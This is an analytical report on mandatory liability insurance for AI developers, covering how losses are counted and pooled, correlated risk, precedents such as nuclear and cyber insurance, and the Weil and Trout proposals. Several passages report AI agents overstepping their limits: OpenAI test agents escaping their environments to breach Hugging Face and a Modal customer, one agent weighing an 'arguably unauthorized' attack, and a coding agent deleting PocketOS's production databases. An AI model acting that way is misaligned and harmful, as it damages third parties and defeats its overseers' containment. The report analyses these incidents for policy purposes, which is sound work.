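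A state that counts occurrences by their effects would most naturally count each victim's loss separately. Besides Hugging Face, the agents affected a customer of Modal, another cloud platform, by taking over an application the customer was running there. If a court also separately counted the loss of every Hugging Face customer whose data leaked, many losses could fall below the retention.

Stewarts says that thousands of agent actions might be one event, several attacks or a series with one cause, but does not say which it favours. The question is open, and the answer would depend at least as much on the policy's wording as on the facts.

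### Was it an accident?

A general liability policy covers accidents and excludes harm that the policyholder expected or intended. The usual question is what the policyholder, here OpenAI, expected, although the agents clearly acted on purpose in some sense. One agent's reasoning included the statement that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", and the agent continued to consider it.

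There is a good argument that this was an accident on OpenAI's part. The company says no human directed the agents' actions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Stewarts suggests that policyholders start from the position that intent is a state of a human mind, so a machine's conduct can't be their intentional wrongdoing.

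In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that a construction company's alleged negligence in hiring and supervising an employee could be an accident under its insurance policy, even though the employee had deliberately sexually abused a student at a school where the company was working. If courts treat AI agents like employees, a developer that negligently failed to supervise its agents could be covered in California.

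The insurer's best reply is that OpenAI should have foreseen the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. But liability insurance normally covers this kind of carelessness, and many courts require the insurer to show that the policyholder knew harm was practically certain. That is hard to show for the first breach and easier for each later one. If a developer repeats the same test with the same safeguards after its agents have already attacked somebody, it will find it harder to call the next attack an accident.

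SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists whether AI harm is an "occurrence" at all among the questions that courts still have to answer.

### When the count is zero

A loss may also not be an insured event for reasons unrelated to intent. Standard general liability policies cover damage to tangible property, and their current wording excludes electronic data from that definition. If AI agents only copied or deleted another company's files, there may be no insured property damage, however large the financial loss.

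Cyber policies cover data, but usually on the assumption that someone broke in. Reuters describes the case of a company that gives an agent access to its network to fix security problems, and the agent then exposes sensitive data. There is no conventional hacker, and perhaps no unauthorised access at the outset. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports a similar case from April 2026, in which a coding agent using valid credentials deleted PocketOS Software's production databases and backups in nine seconds.

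Commentators disagree about whether insurance covers even a real break-in if no human is behind it. Rosanes, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, claims that most current policies require a human attacker. Stewarts disagrees, and its reading seems the better guide for British policies, but a company has to check its own. *When AI Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, also says it is far from clear that an agent's autonomous act triggers existing cover.

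A developer that successfully argues that the harm was one occurrence can end up with no cover. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers, fearing correlated losses, exclude any event in which a single AI failure hits many customers at once. Under such a clause, a developer that proves one flaw injured all 1,000 patients may give the insurer grounds to deny the claim.

### Could better definitions solve this?

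A legislature that makes insurance compulsory could also define the insured event. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a special liability regime for "Critical AI Occurrences", defined as events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". The criteria might include the amount of money lost, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as biological weapons), and harm to critical infrastructure. Developers would be liable for these events without proof of negligence, as part of a wider scheme modelled on the one for nuclear power.

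This would settle the argument over accidents, because a statute can require cover for an agent's deliberate act, but it would not settle how many events had occurred. If the threshold were $1 billion, the 1,000 patients' losses of $5 million each would qualify only if the law added them together as one event. The statute would need its own rule for grouping losses, or an official with the power to declare that an event has happened.

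Officials can be cautious about such declarations. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided it was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the legal category that strips nuclear companies of several defences. The near-miss part of Trout's definition would be even harder to apply. The Hugging Face breach did no reported damage, but an official would have to decide whether it could easily have been catastrophic. If the official decided that it could, Hugging Face could presumably recover its clean-up costs without proving that OpenAI had been negligent.

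The definition suits sudden disasters best. Tran sorts risks by their complexity and by how long a response takes, and ranks gradual, diffuse harms among the hardest for insurers and governments to manage. A chatbot that slowly worsened many users' mental health might never meet a test based on weapons or infrastructure. Even a dollar threshold would be hard to apply if nobody could say when the event began.

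#### Retentions per model release

*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* proposes that a developer should bear the first part of the losses, called a retention, from each model release or safety update. Because one bad release can produce many claims, the policy would define a "release event" by tracing the defect through successive versions and setting a time window. It would also cap the number of retentions for one chain of failures. If the flawed medical model went through three versions, the developer might owe three retentions of $10 million each. A cap of two would reduce the total from $30 million to $20 million. A small company might have to post collateral to ensure it could pay its share.

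This works well for the 1,000 patients with losses of $5 million, because their losses would no longer each fall below the retention. But the policy must also specify what the limit applies to. If the limit applies to the release as well, the insurer pays $100 million. If it still applies to each patient separately, the insurer pays up to its total of $500 million. The memo separately suggests capping what an insurer pays for any one model version, which would reduce the payment.

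A larger gap is harm from unreleased models. In the Hugging Face breach, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, so there was no release to attach a retention to. A law could treat the start of internal testing as a release. This would be sensible if the most dangerous models spend months inside a company before release. Harm from several developers' models acting together would still have no single release to attach to, and a slow harm could outlast the time window. Developers might also delay safety updates if each one exposes them to another retention. The cap would reduce this problem, and a rule that these updates never start a new retention would remove it.

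#### Clauses that group related claims

Insurers already write clauses that treat related claims as one. These clauses need no new law, and they can work for slow harms because a claims-made policy often assigns all related claims to the year of the first one. The wording matters a great deal, because English courts read "event" more narrowly than "originating cause". An event happens at a particular time and place, while a cause can be a continuing state of affairs, so a flaw in a model more easily counts as a cause than as an event.

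As the World Trade Center case showed, grouping losses as one event helps a policyholder with many small losses and hurts one with a few large ones. With 1,000 losses of $5 million each, a grouping clause raises the insurer's payment from nothing to $100 million. With losses of $50 million each, it lowers the payment from $500 million to $100 million. Because grouped losses share one limit, the victims who claim first can also receive all the money, leaving nothing for someone whose illness appears five years later.

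A mandate could make the number of occurrences matter much less by applying the retention and the limit once a year to all AI claims together. With one $10 million retention and one $500 million limit, the insurer would pay $500 million to the 1,000 patients at either level of loss, however many occurrences a court found. This cover would cost more than a policy with a $100 million limit per occurrence. A disaster in March could also leave nothing for another in October, so the law would have to require the developer to buy more insurance before it carried on.

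No definition of an event helps people whose losses are too small to sue over. If a model's bad financial advice costs ten million users $300 each, they lose $3 billion in total, but few would hire a lawyer over $300, and many would never learn that the model was at fault. Unless a class action or a regulator combines those losses into a claim, in practice neither the developer nor its liability insurer pays anything.

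## Why are AI losses hard to pool and price?

Even a policy that defines the insured event perfectly is hard to sell if one event can cause losses for most of an insurer's customers. An insurer can pay one customer far more than that customer's premium because most of the others have no loss that year. AI threatens this arrangement because thousands of companies may depend on the same model.

### How pooling works and fails

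Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. On average ten of them have a loss, which costs the insurer $100 million, or $100,000 per policyholder.

If the losses are independent, meaning that one loss doesn't make another more likely, the yearly total stays fairly close to $100 million. Its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies from year to year, is about $31 million. An insurer with $200 million available would fall short less than once in 500 years.

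Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the only danger is a flaw that makes it fail for all of them at once. Each company still has a 1% chance of losing $10 million a year, and the average total loss is still $100 million a year. But the insurer now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. With $200 million, it could pay only 2% of that $10 billion.

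Losses that hit many policyholders at once because they share a cause also cost more to insure. To be sure it can pay $10 billion if a shared flaw causes all the losses together, the insurer needs about that much capital. If investors want 8% a year for putting it at risk, the capital costs $800 million a year on top of the $100 million of expected losses, so each policyholder pays about $900,000. If the losses are independent, expected losses are the same, but the insurer needs only $200 million of capital, which costs $16 million a year, and each policyholder pays about $116,000. The insurer charges nearly eight times as much to cover the shared flaw, even though it knows the exact probability of loss in both cases.

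### Why more policyholders don't solve the problem

Let *n* be the number of policyholders and *σ* the standard deviation of one policyholder's yearly loss, here about $995,000. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two policyholders' losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of the average loss per policyholder is:

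*σ*² × [(1 − *ρ*)/*n* + *ρ*]

The term (1 − *ρ*)/*n* comes from each company's own luck, and it shrinks as the pool grows because one company's bad year coincides with good years for others. The standalone *ρ* comes from the shared cause. Adding policyholders that use the same model doesn't reduce it, because they fail in the same year as everyone else.

The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss. The expected loss is $100,000 per policyholder throughout.

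| Policyholders | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $99,000 | $140,000 | $328,000 | $995,000 |
| 1,000 | $31,000 | $104,000 | $316,000 | $995,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $315,000 | $995,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between companies' losses more than triples the standard deviation for a pool of 1,000 companies, compared with independent losses. If each company has a 1% chance of a loss each year, a correlation of roughly 0.01 results when that risk includes a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw that hits every company and the rest is independent. An insurer could easily miss the correlation, because ten years of claims records would have a 99.9% chance of containing no such failure, and the losses would look independent.

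Weil, Pistillo and colleagues warn in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024) that if there are only a few frontier developers, one model's failure may affect many applications. CSIS reports that Aon's Kevin Kalinich thought insurers could absorb one company's large loss, but told the Financial Times that they can't afford a developer's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

An insurer could limit how many of its customers depend on any one model, much as property insurers limit how many houses they cover on one stretch of coast. If the 1,000 companies were split evenly among four models that failed independently, one model's failure would cost $2.5 billion instead of $10 billion, but the chance of at least one failure in a year would rise from 1% to about 4%. Four models are still far too few for ordinary pooling, and they might share flaws if their developers trained them on similar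 data.

Insurers often lack the information to set such limits. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market. According to CSIS, the survey found that insurers collect little data on customers' use of AI and don't always know whether a customer uses it at all.

### Two software failures that hit many companies at once

Ordinary software has already caused correlated losses. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion, and Trout puts insured losses at $3 billion, or 30% of that.

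In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that this cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Trout cites an estimate of $400 million to $1.5 billion for insured losses. That is at most 28% of the $5.4 billion, and the insured share of all losses was probably lower, because smaller and foreign companies lost money too.

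Both failures were small compared with an AI catastrophe. Insurers coped with them, but most of the cost fell on the companies affected. In the CrowdStrike case, this was partly because cyber policies often pay for lost business only after an outage has lasted several hours. A flawed AI model could do damage for much longer if its errors were harder to notice than a computer crash.

### Berliner's nine criteria

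In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025) applied them to generative AI:

| Criterion | Problem with generative AI | Fails outright? |
|---|---|---|
| Random losses | Without systematic testing, insurers can't tell whether failures happen by chance | No |
| Manageable maximum loss | One failure could disrupt services across an economy | Yes |
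| Moderate average loss | Misinformation or regulatory fines could make a typical loss very large | Yes |
| Frequent enough losses | Past data are scarce, and uses of AI differ widely | No |
| Little information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty pushes up prices, which small firms may not afford | No |
| Acceptable coverage limits | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
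| Consistency with public policy | Cover for harmful or biased content may be unacceptable | No |
| Legal permissibility | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing | No |

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) singles out the same three failures in its summary of the assessment. CSIS repeats the results inconsistently. It says in one passage that five more criteria are under strain and in another that all six others are at risk. The second passage also lists loss frequency as a failure instead of average loss.

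The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion. They also concern ordinary businesses that use generative AI, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier developers. At least one rating looks too optimistic for catastrophes. The Association expects AI losses to become frequent enough to study in the medium term, which is plausible for chatbot errors, but if catastrophes became that frequent, the harm itself would be a much bigger problem than how to insure it.

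An insurer that priced fraud, defamation and copyright separately would see a narrower range of AI losses in each, so the case that AI has no stable average loss is weaker than it looks. CSIS compares an award of 812 Canadian dollars over an Air Canada chatbot's mistake, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes all four to AI systems that confidently generate false content, but criminals used AI to deceive Arup, and Anthropic settled over pirated books.

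Information asymmetry, where customers know more about their risk than the insurer does, can drive safer customers out of a pool and leave the insurer with losses. Suppose half of the 1,000 policyholders have a 0.5% chance of losing $10 million and the other half have a 1.5% chance. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average expected loss of $100,000. The safer companies are paying twice their own expected loss, and many may leave. If they all do, the insurer loses an average of $50,000 on each policyholder that stays.

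Adverse selection occurs when the customers most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy insurance. The Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers found hints of this with AI. Companies that used generative AI often, or had suffered severe failures with it, showed higher demand for cover. A contributor from the insurer Tokio Marine adds that insurers can often judge cyber risk from public data, whereas a company's AI use is mostly not visible from outside.

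### Have insurers priced rare disasters before?

Scarce data make pricing harder, but insurers have sold cover for disasters that had very few precedents. Trout examines their record with cyberattacks, pandemics, terrorism and nuclear accidents. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although it did not fund his research.

#### Cyberattacks

Insurers judge their pricing partly by the loss ratio (claims as a percentage of premiums), and usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya cyberattack, American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4%. Among the insurers that write the largest and most complex cyber policies, even the worst hit rarely had loss ratios much above 130%, and they typically recovered within a year or two. Trout concludes that the industry has priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well overall.

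NotPetya is weaker support for this than it appears, because cyber policies bore only part of the loss. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, which would not appear in cyber insurers' loss ratios. An AI catastrophe could likewise lead to claims under policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses, known as silent cover.

Cyber insurance loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which moved employees onto poorly secured home computers and gave criminals new ways to deceive them. Prices and loss ratios have since returned to earlier levels.

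#### Pandemics and terrorism

Life insurers had modelled epidemics for years and came through Covid-19 fairly well. Insurers covering lost business income did much worse. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many thought they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

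Trout concludes that insurers price a danger competently once they have recognised it, even with little data, but fail badly when they haven't. This is moderately encouraging for pricing the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism or an attack on a power grid, which experts already discuss, but less so for indirect effects, which surprised cyber insurers during the pandemic.

#### Nuclear accidents

The best evidence that insurers can manage without much data comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers that covers reactors, inspects each site and can add a surcharge to the site's premium. The pool's ratings of plants correlate with the safety regulator's reports and the industry's safety index, so it seems able to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

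Trout also compares two estimates of how often a reactor's core would suffer serious damage. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), which he cites, found that insurers' premiums implied about one such accident per 400 years of reactor operation. An official 1975 study had estimated one per 20,000 years. With 100 reactors, the insurers' figure means an accident every four years, and the official figure means one every 200 years. A 1992 retrospective study used the accident record and found the insurers' figure more accurate.

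A premium covers capital costs and uncertainty as well as expected losses, so it can make the insurer look more pessimistic than it is. In the shared-model example, someone who treated the whole $900,000 premium as expected loss would infer a 9% chance of failure when the true chance was 1%.

The estimate also fits the later record poorly. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981 without another core-damage accident, whereas at least ten would be expected at a rate of one per 400 reactor-years. Operators and regulators improved safety after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may still have been right when they set those premiums.

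### Why AI may be harder to price than a reactor

Developers replace AI models within months or a few years, whereas a reactor can run for decades on much the same design. If a developer releases a new model every six months, a one-year policy may have to cover a model that didn't exist when the insurer set the premium, and ten years of claims would come from about 20 models.

There are also far fewer developers than reactors. If five frontier developers operate for ten years without a catastrophe, that gives 50 developer-years of evidence. Even if each had a 6% chance of catastrophe every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in that time. With 100 reactors over the same decade, a record without catastrophe would be equally unlikely if each reactor's yearly chance were only about 0.3%, so that record would be evidence against much smaller risks.

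Fifty years without a catastrophe are consistent with a yearly risk of 6% or of 0.1%. If any catastrophe used up the whole limit of a $500 million policy, the insurer's expected yearly payment would be $30 million at the higher risk and $500,000 at the lower.

Claims from everyday AI failures may not help insurers price catastrophic risk, and could even mislead them. Weil and colleagues expect harm from AI systems that aren't capable enough for their task to become rarer as the technology improves. But they think harm from misaligned systems, which pursue goals their users don't share, may increase. An insurer that saw fewer chatbot errors each year might cut its premiums while the risk of a catastrophe was growing.

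Better records would narrow the uncertainty somewhat. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the system aviation workers use to report safety problems. Reports of near misses would be especially useful, because an insurer could learn from the Hugging Face breach without waiting for a similar attack to cause a blackout. Until such data exist, insurers can set rough prices based on a developer's size and the industries that use its models, but those prices do little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

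Based on conversations with insurers, Trout reports that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover if the law required frontier developers to buy it. They would charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. A developer buying $300 million of cover would therefore pay $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects the private market to fail much beyond $500 million. Missing data probably explain much of the high price, but the size of the possible losses and the chance that many occur at once better explain why insurers would refuse to sell more.

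Even a well-informed insurer charges only for what it might have to pay. If a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm and a policy with a $500 million limit, the insurer's expected payment is $5 million a year. It would be the same if the harm were $1 billion.

The successes in Trout's case studies also have this limitation, as he partly acknowledges. After inflation, American Nuclear Insurers has not substantially raised its maximum cover since 1957, and cyber insurers use exclusions and low limits for catastrophic scenarios. One 2023 estimate put American insurers' losses from a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe at $30 billion. That year, Lloyd's described a scenario that would cost the American economy $1.1 trillion over five years. The two estimates measure different things, but insurers have clearly priced only a small part of the worst case.

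A higher policy limit would make the premium reflect more of the harm, but only up to the amount the insurer could pay, because an insurer can also lack the assets to pay a judgment in full.

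## Would compulsory insurance make developers more careful?

Compulsory insurance could make a developer more careful if the insurer charges less for safe conduct or refuses to cover dangerous conduct. If the insurer does neither, the policy still provides more money to compensate victims, but the developer may take less care to prevent accidents that are covered in full.

### The $200 million precaution, with insurance

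The developer in the original precaution example had $20 billion to lose and would not spend $200 million a year to halve a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. Suppose the law makes it buy $30 billion of liability cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. Without the precaution, the premium is 1% of $30 billion, or $300 million a year.

If the insurer halves the premium when the developer takes the precaution, the developer saves $150 million in addition to cutting its own expected loss by $100 million, as before. The total gain is $250 million, so the developer buys the precaution. Its incentive is the same as if it had $50 billion exposed instead of $20 billion. But if the insurer charges $300 million either way, the gain stays at $100 million and the developer still won't buy the precaution.

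A partial discount can be enough. Let *r* be the share of the fall in expected claims that the insurer passes on as a lower premium, and let *d*, *A* and *L* again stand for the drop in the chance of catastrophe, the developer's own money and the policy limit. The developer's yearly gain from the precaution is:

*d* × (*A* + *r* × *L*)

In this example, *r* has to exceed two-thirds, which means a discount of more than $100 million.

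No insurer sells anything close to $30 billion of AI cover. Trout expects the private market to fail for cover much above $500 million, and the mandate he favours would start at about $2 billion. With $2 billion of cover and a full discount, the developer's gain from the precaution rises from $100 million to only $110 million, which would change its decision only if the precaution cost between those two amounts a year. The $200 million precaution becomes worthwhile only with more than $20 billion of cover.

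Anthropic and OpenAI already have far more than $40 billion to lose at recent valuations. If a company that rich skips the precaution, it probably thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than 1%, doubts that a court would hold it liable, or fears losing ground to rivals. A $20 million premium for $2 billion of cover would hardly change its decision. An insurer's power over such a company would come mostly from the ability to refuse cover, which might change the decision because a mandate would make it illegal to operate uninsured.

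### Could insurance make developers less careful?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once somebody else bears the loss. The next table shows what the developer gains each year by halving a 1% chance of an accident. Its policy has a $30 billion limit and no retention.

| Harm from the accident | No insurance | Insured, same premium either way | Insured, premium fully reflects the precaution |
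|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $250 million |

With a flat premium, insurance removes all of the developer's financial incentive to prevent the $10 billion accident. It doesn't weaken the incentive to prevent the $100 billion accident, because the developer would lose its $20 billion with or without insurance. A retention would restore some of the incentive to prevent the smaller accident. If the developer paid the first $5 billion itself, it would again gain from the precaution, by $25 million.

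This is a good reason to aim a mandate at losses that would ruin the developer. Trout makes a similar point about smaller harms, but for a different reason. Customers leave a company whose product keeps hurting them, so the market already punishes many ordinary failures. It does much less to protect people who aren't customers, such as patients at a hospital attacked by someone else's AI agent.

### Weil's proposal to make insurers the inspectors

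Several American proposals rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check how developers manage their risks. The developer would usually choose and pay its own checker. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies depended on fees from the companies whose securities they rated. He would have insurers do the checking, because they would lose money if they approved a dangerous developer.

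His scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The law sets a minimum amount of liability cover for developers, and regulators check that insurers are solvent and follow the usual conduct rules.
2. The insurer assesses the developer with its own specialists or an outside firm. It sets a price using the computing power behind a model, the results of safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys the model.
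3. The insurer keeps monitoring during the policy year, and can make continued cover depend on fixing a safety problem.
4. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, triggers a fresh assessment. Ordinary updates do not.
5. The insurer discloses its risk assessments and is liable for false ones.

Weil admits that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer can lose no more than its own capital. On those risks, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore keep public oversight for them and require insurance only for the insurable layer, the part of possible losses that private capital could pay.

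It would be hard to write a law that holds insurers liable for false risk assessments. If an insurer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and one happens, the estimate may still have been right. A court would have to decide whether the insurer had been dishonest or careless. A very large catastrophe might also bankrupt the insurer, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it little extra reason to be careful. Penalties would work better if a regulator could impose them before a catastrophe, for instance when an insurer ignores a failed safety test.

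Supporters of independent verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation. Weil argues that its history supports insurance better than it supports independent verifiers. The organisation began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. He also cites boiler inspections and the conditions that aviation insurers set for aircraft and pilots. These are good examples of insurers acquiring technical skill, but fires and boiler explosions were common enough that a careless insurer would lose money fairly soon. An insurer that ignores a 1% yearly risk has about a 90% chance of going ten years without paying for its mistake, and meanwhile it can charge less than its competitors.

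Developers would also still choose their insurer, so they could pick a lenient one. Weil replies that an insurer that charges too little must eventually pay the claims, whereas a lenient auditor doesn't have to. That holds for losses an insurer expects to see, but for rare ones, much depends on whether solvency regulators make the insurer hold enough capital. Regulators would need to know something about AI after all, both to judge how much capital is enough and to set the minimum amount of cover.

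For the worst cases, he answers that many of the same precautions reduce both small and large losses. Tighter security and stronger containment might have stopped the Hugging Face breach, and they would also make it harder for a model to escape and do far more damage. But an insurer with a $500 million limit would undervalue precautions that matter only in a catastrophe, such as screening out the few users who want help with a biological weapon.

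### Trout's narrow, deep mandate

Trout compares two ways of designing an insurance mandate and strongly prefers the narrow one:

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, many of them small and frequent | Specific catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure |
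| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Insurers with a high financial rating, but no pure captives |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several specialist insurers to compete for customers. They would sell small policies, make some effort to study the risk and otherwise mostly wait to learn from claims. If the law let them exclude catastrophes, they almost certainly would. The mandate might still clarify who has AI cover, but he thinks it would do little to reduce harm.

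An insurer that covers catastrophes under a $2 billion policy can't afford to wait for claims, so it has to study the danger beforehand. Trout would also require the insurer to search for new threats, because insurers have done worst with dangers nobody had thought of.

#### Why he would bar captives

Large companies often satisfy insurance mandates with pure captives, which insure only their owner, and Trout expects Google and Microsoft to do the same for AI. He objects that a captive shares its parent's outlook. If executives underestimate a danger or feel they must release a model before a competitor does, their own subsidiary is unlikely to stop them. A captive also has no other customers, so it can ignore a downgrade from a rating agency.

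Another of his reasons concerns developers too small to insure themselves. If the richest companies left the market, insurers would have fewer customers and less reason to build expertise. The remaining developers might then find no cover.

A captive insurer could still hold money to pay victims, so banning captives makes sense only if the aim is to have an outsider judge the risk. A compromise would let a captive pay part of the loss while an independent insurer shared each layer of coverage and controlled the safety conditions. Trout doesn't discuss this arrangement.

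#### A mutual or a compulsory pool

Private insurers probably won't choose to sell $2 billion of cover, so Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. If they refused, the government would threaten to set up a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers share a risk that the ordinary market won't take. He expects the pool to charge more than the mutual and do somewhat less to prevent losses.

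Mutuals have the best record among insurers that try to reduce accidents, according to the research Trout reviews. Their members know the business, can put pressure on one another, and keep the savings from fewer claims. If five developers owned a mutual equally and one caused a $2 billion loss, each would bear $400 million, so each would have a reason to watch the others.

One weakness of the nuclear comparison is that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, whereas most American nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions. Those operators lent engineers to one another's safety programmes, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would want the other's engineers examining an unreleased model. The mutual would probably need its own inspectors, and competition law might limit what its members could agree on.

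The members might also reject an expensive precaution. Halving a 1% annual chance of a $2 billion claim saves the mutual $10 million a year on average, and that saving alone would not justify making a member spend $200 million. Members might still require the precaution to protect the industry's reputation, since an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island would hurt every developer.

Trout identifies a further problem with having a single insurer for the whole industry. A negligence claim often fails if the developer took the same precautions as its competitors, so an insurer that covers all of them can limit claims by keeping the usual precautions modest. It would help the worst developers catch up, but might oppose research showing that every developer should do more. Strict liability would remove this incentive from Trout's scheme, because a developer would pay for the harm whatever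 precautions its competitors took.

### The case against relying on insurers

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubted that insurers generally make good regulators. Trout, who disagrees with them about AI, accepts much of their argument. Insurers sometimes underprice a risk to win customers. They may also spend too little on prevention, because a rival can win a policyholder's business once the policyholder has become safer. If an insurer spends $5 million teaching a developer to contain its agents, a competitor that spent nothing can then offer that developer a cheaper policy.

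A mandate solves only part of this problem. The safer developer can't drop its insurance, but it can still move to the competing insurer. A single mutual or pool would prevent that, which is one of Trout's better arguments for having one.

Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff applied similar doubts to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They draw on cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to tell which companies have good security. A liability insurer can also save money either by helping its customer prevent harm or by helping it avoid being held responsible for harm.

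After a data breach, American insurers often send in a law firm, which hires the technical investigators so that lawyer-client privilege may keep their findings out of later lawsuits. When investigators write less down, victims' lawyers have less to use, but the company and other insurers also have less to learn from. An AI insurer could likewise advise a developer not to record that its AI agents had tried to leave a test environment. That would lower the insurer's expected claims but make another attempt more likely.

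#### How Trout replies

On pricing, Trout answers that insurers don't need to measure each developer's precautions exactly. They can refuse cover unless the developer adopts a specific safeguard, as cyber insurers did when they began requiring multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). An AI insurer might require defences against prompt injection, in which hidden text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

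Rough prices can also influence how much a company does, even if they don't make it more careful. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could base premiums on a developer's size and the industries that use its models. A developer might then release fewer models, or keep them out of hospitals. Trout thinks this would help because competition pushes developers to release too much too soon. But if the price is based on size, the developer gets no reward for taking the $200 million precaution, so *r* in the formula is zero.

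Insurers might help developers hide evidence. Strict liability would reduce this danger, since victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. A better remedy is to make developers report incidents to a public body regardless of what their insurer advises.

Other critics worry that insurers would lobby against broader liability, or that private inspection would leave the government without expertise. On lobbying, Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little sign that insurers influenced the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. He takes the worry about government expertise more seriously. Private inspection may work best when companies believe the government will step in if inspection fails, and the government needs some expertise to make that threat believable.

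### What other kinds of insurance have achieved

The clearest evidence that insurers can make firms more careful comes from underground fuel tanks. American tank owners must show that they can pay for leaks, and in many states a public fund covered them at a price that didn't depend on the tank's condition. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), which Trout cites, estimated that a state that closed its fund and switched to private insurance cut leaks by more than 20%. Owners had to meet federal safety rules before and after the switch, so those rules probably don't explain the drop.

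The result is encouraging, but insurers could easily find out a tank's age and material and set premiums to match. They have no equally simple measure of how dangerous an AI model is. The study also compared private insurance with a badly priced public fund rather than with no insurance.

#### Motor insurance

Weil points out that American motor insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests cars and publishes ratings. Trout adds that insurers promoted the airbag and then lobbied the government to require it. Many cars got airbags only because regulation required them.

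Compulsory insurance may have made drivers less careful. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many adopted compulsory insurance. They estimated that traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured. This is worrying for AI because motor insurers have far more data than AI insurers, and drivers have an obvious personal reason to avoid crashes. Most crashes also cost less than the driver's policy limit, so they are more like the $10 billion accident in the table than the $100 billion one.

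#### Workers' compensation

Workers' compensation pays employees for injuries at work without requiring proof of fault. In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989), Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that substantially more American workers would die on the job without it. Insurers often charge large employers more if they have a bad record, which is the kind of pricing Weil has in mind.

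Much of the safety benefit of workers' compensation may come from making employers pay for injuries, rather than from the insurer. A large employer that insures itself has at least as strong a reason to prevent injuries as one that buys insurance. For AI, this supports strict liability more directly than it supports compulsory insurance. Injuries at a large factory are also frequent enough to show whether it is getting safer, but a developer will have no record of catastrophes to judge by until one has happened.

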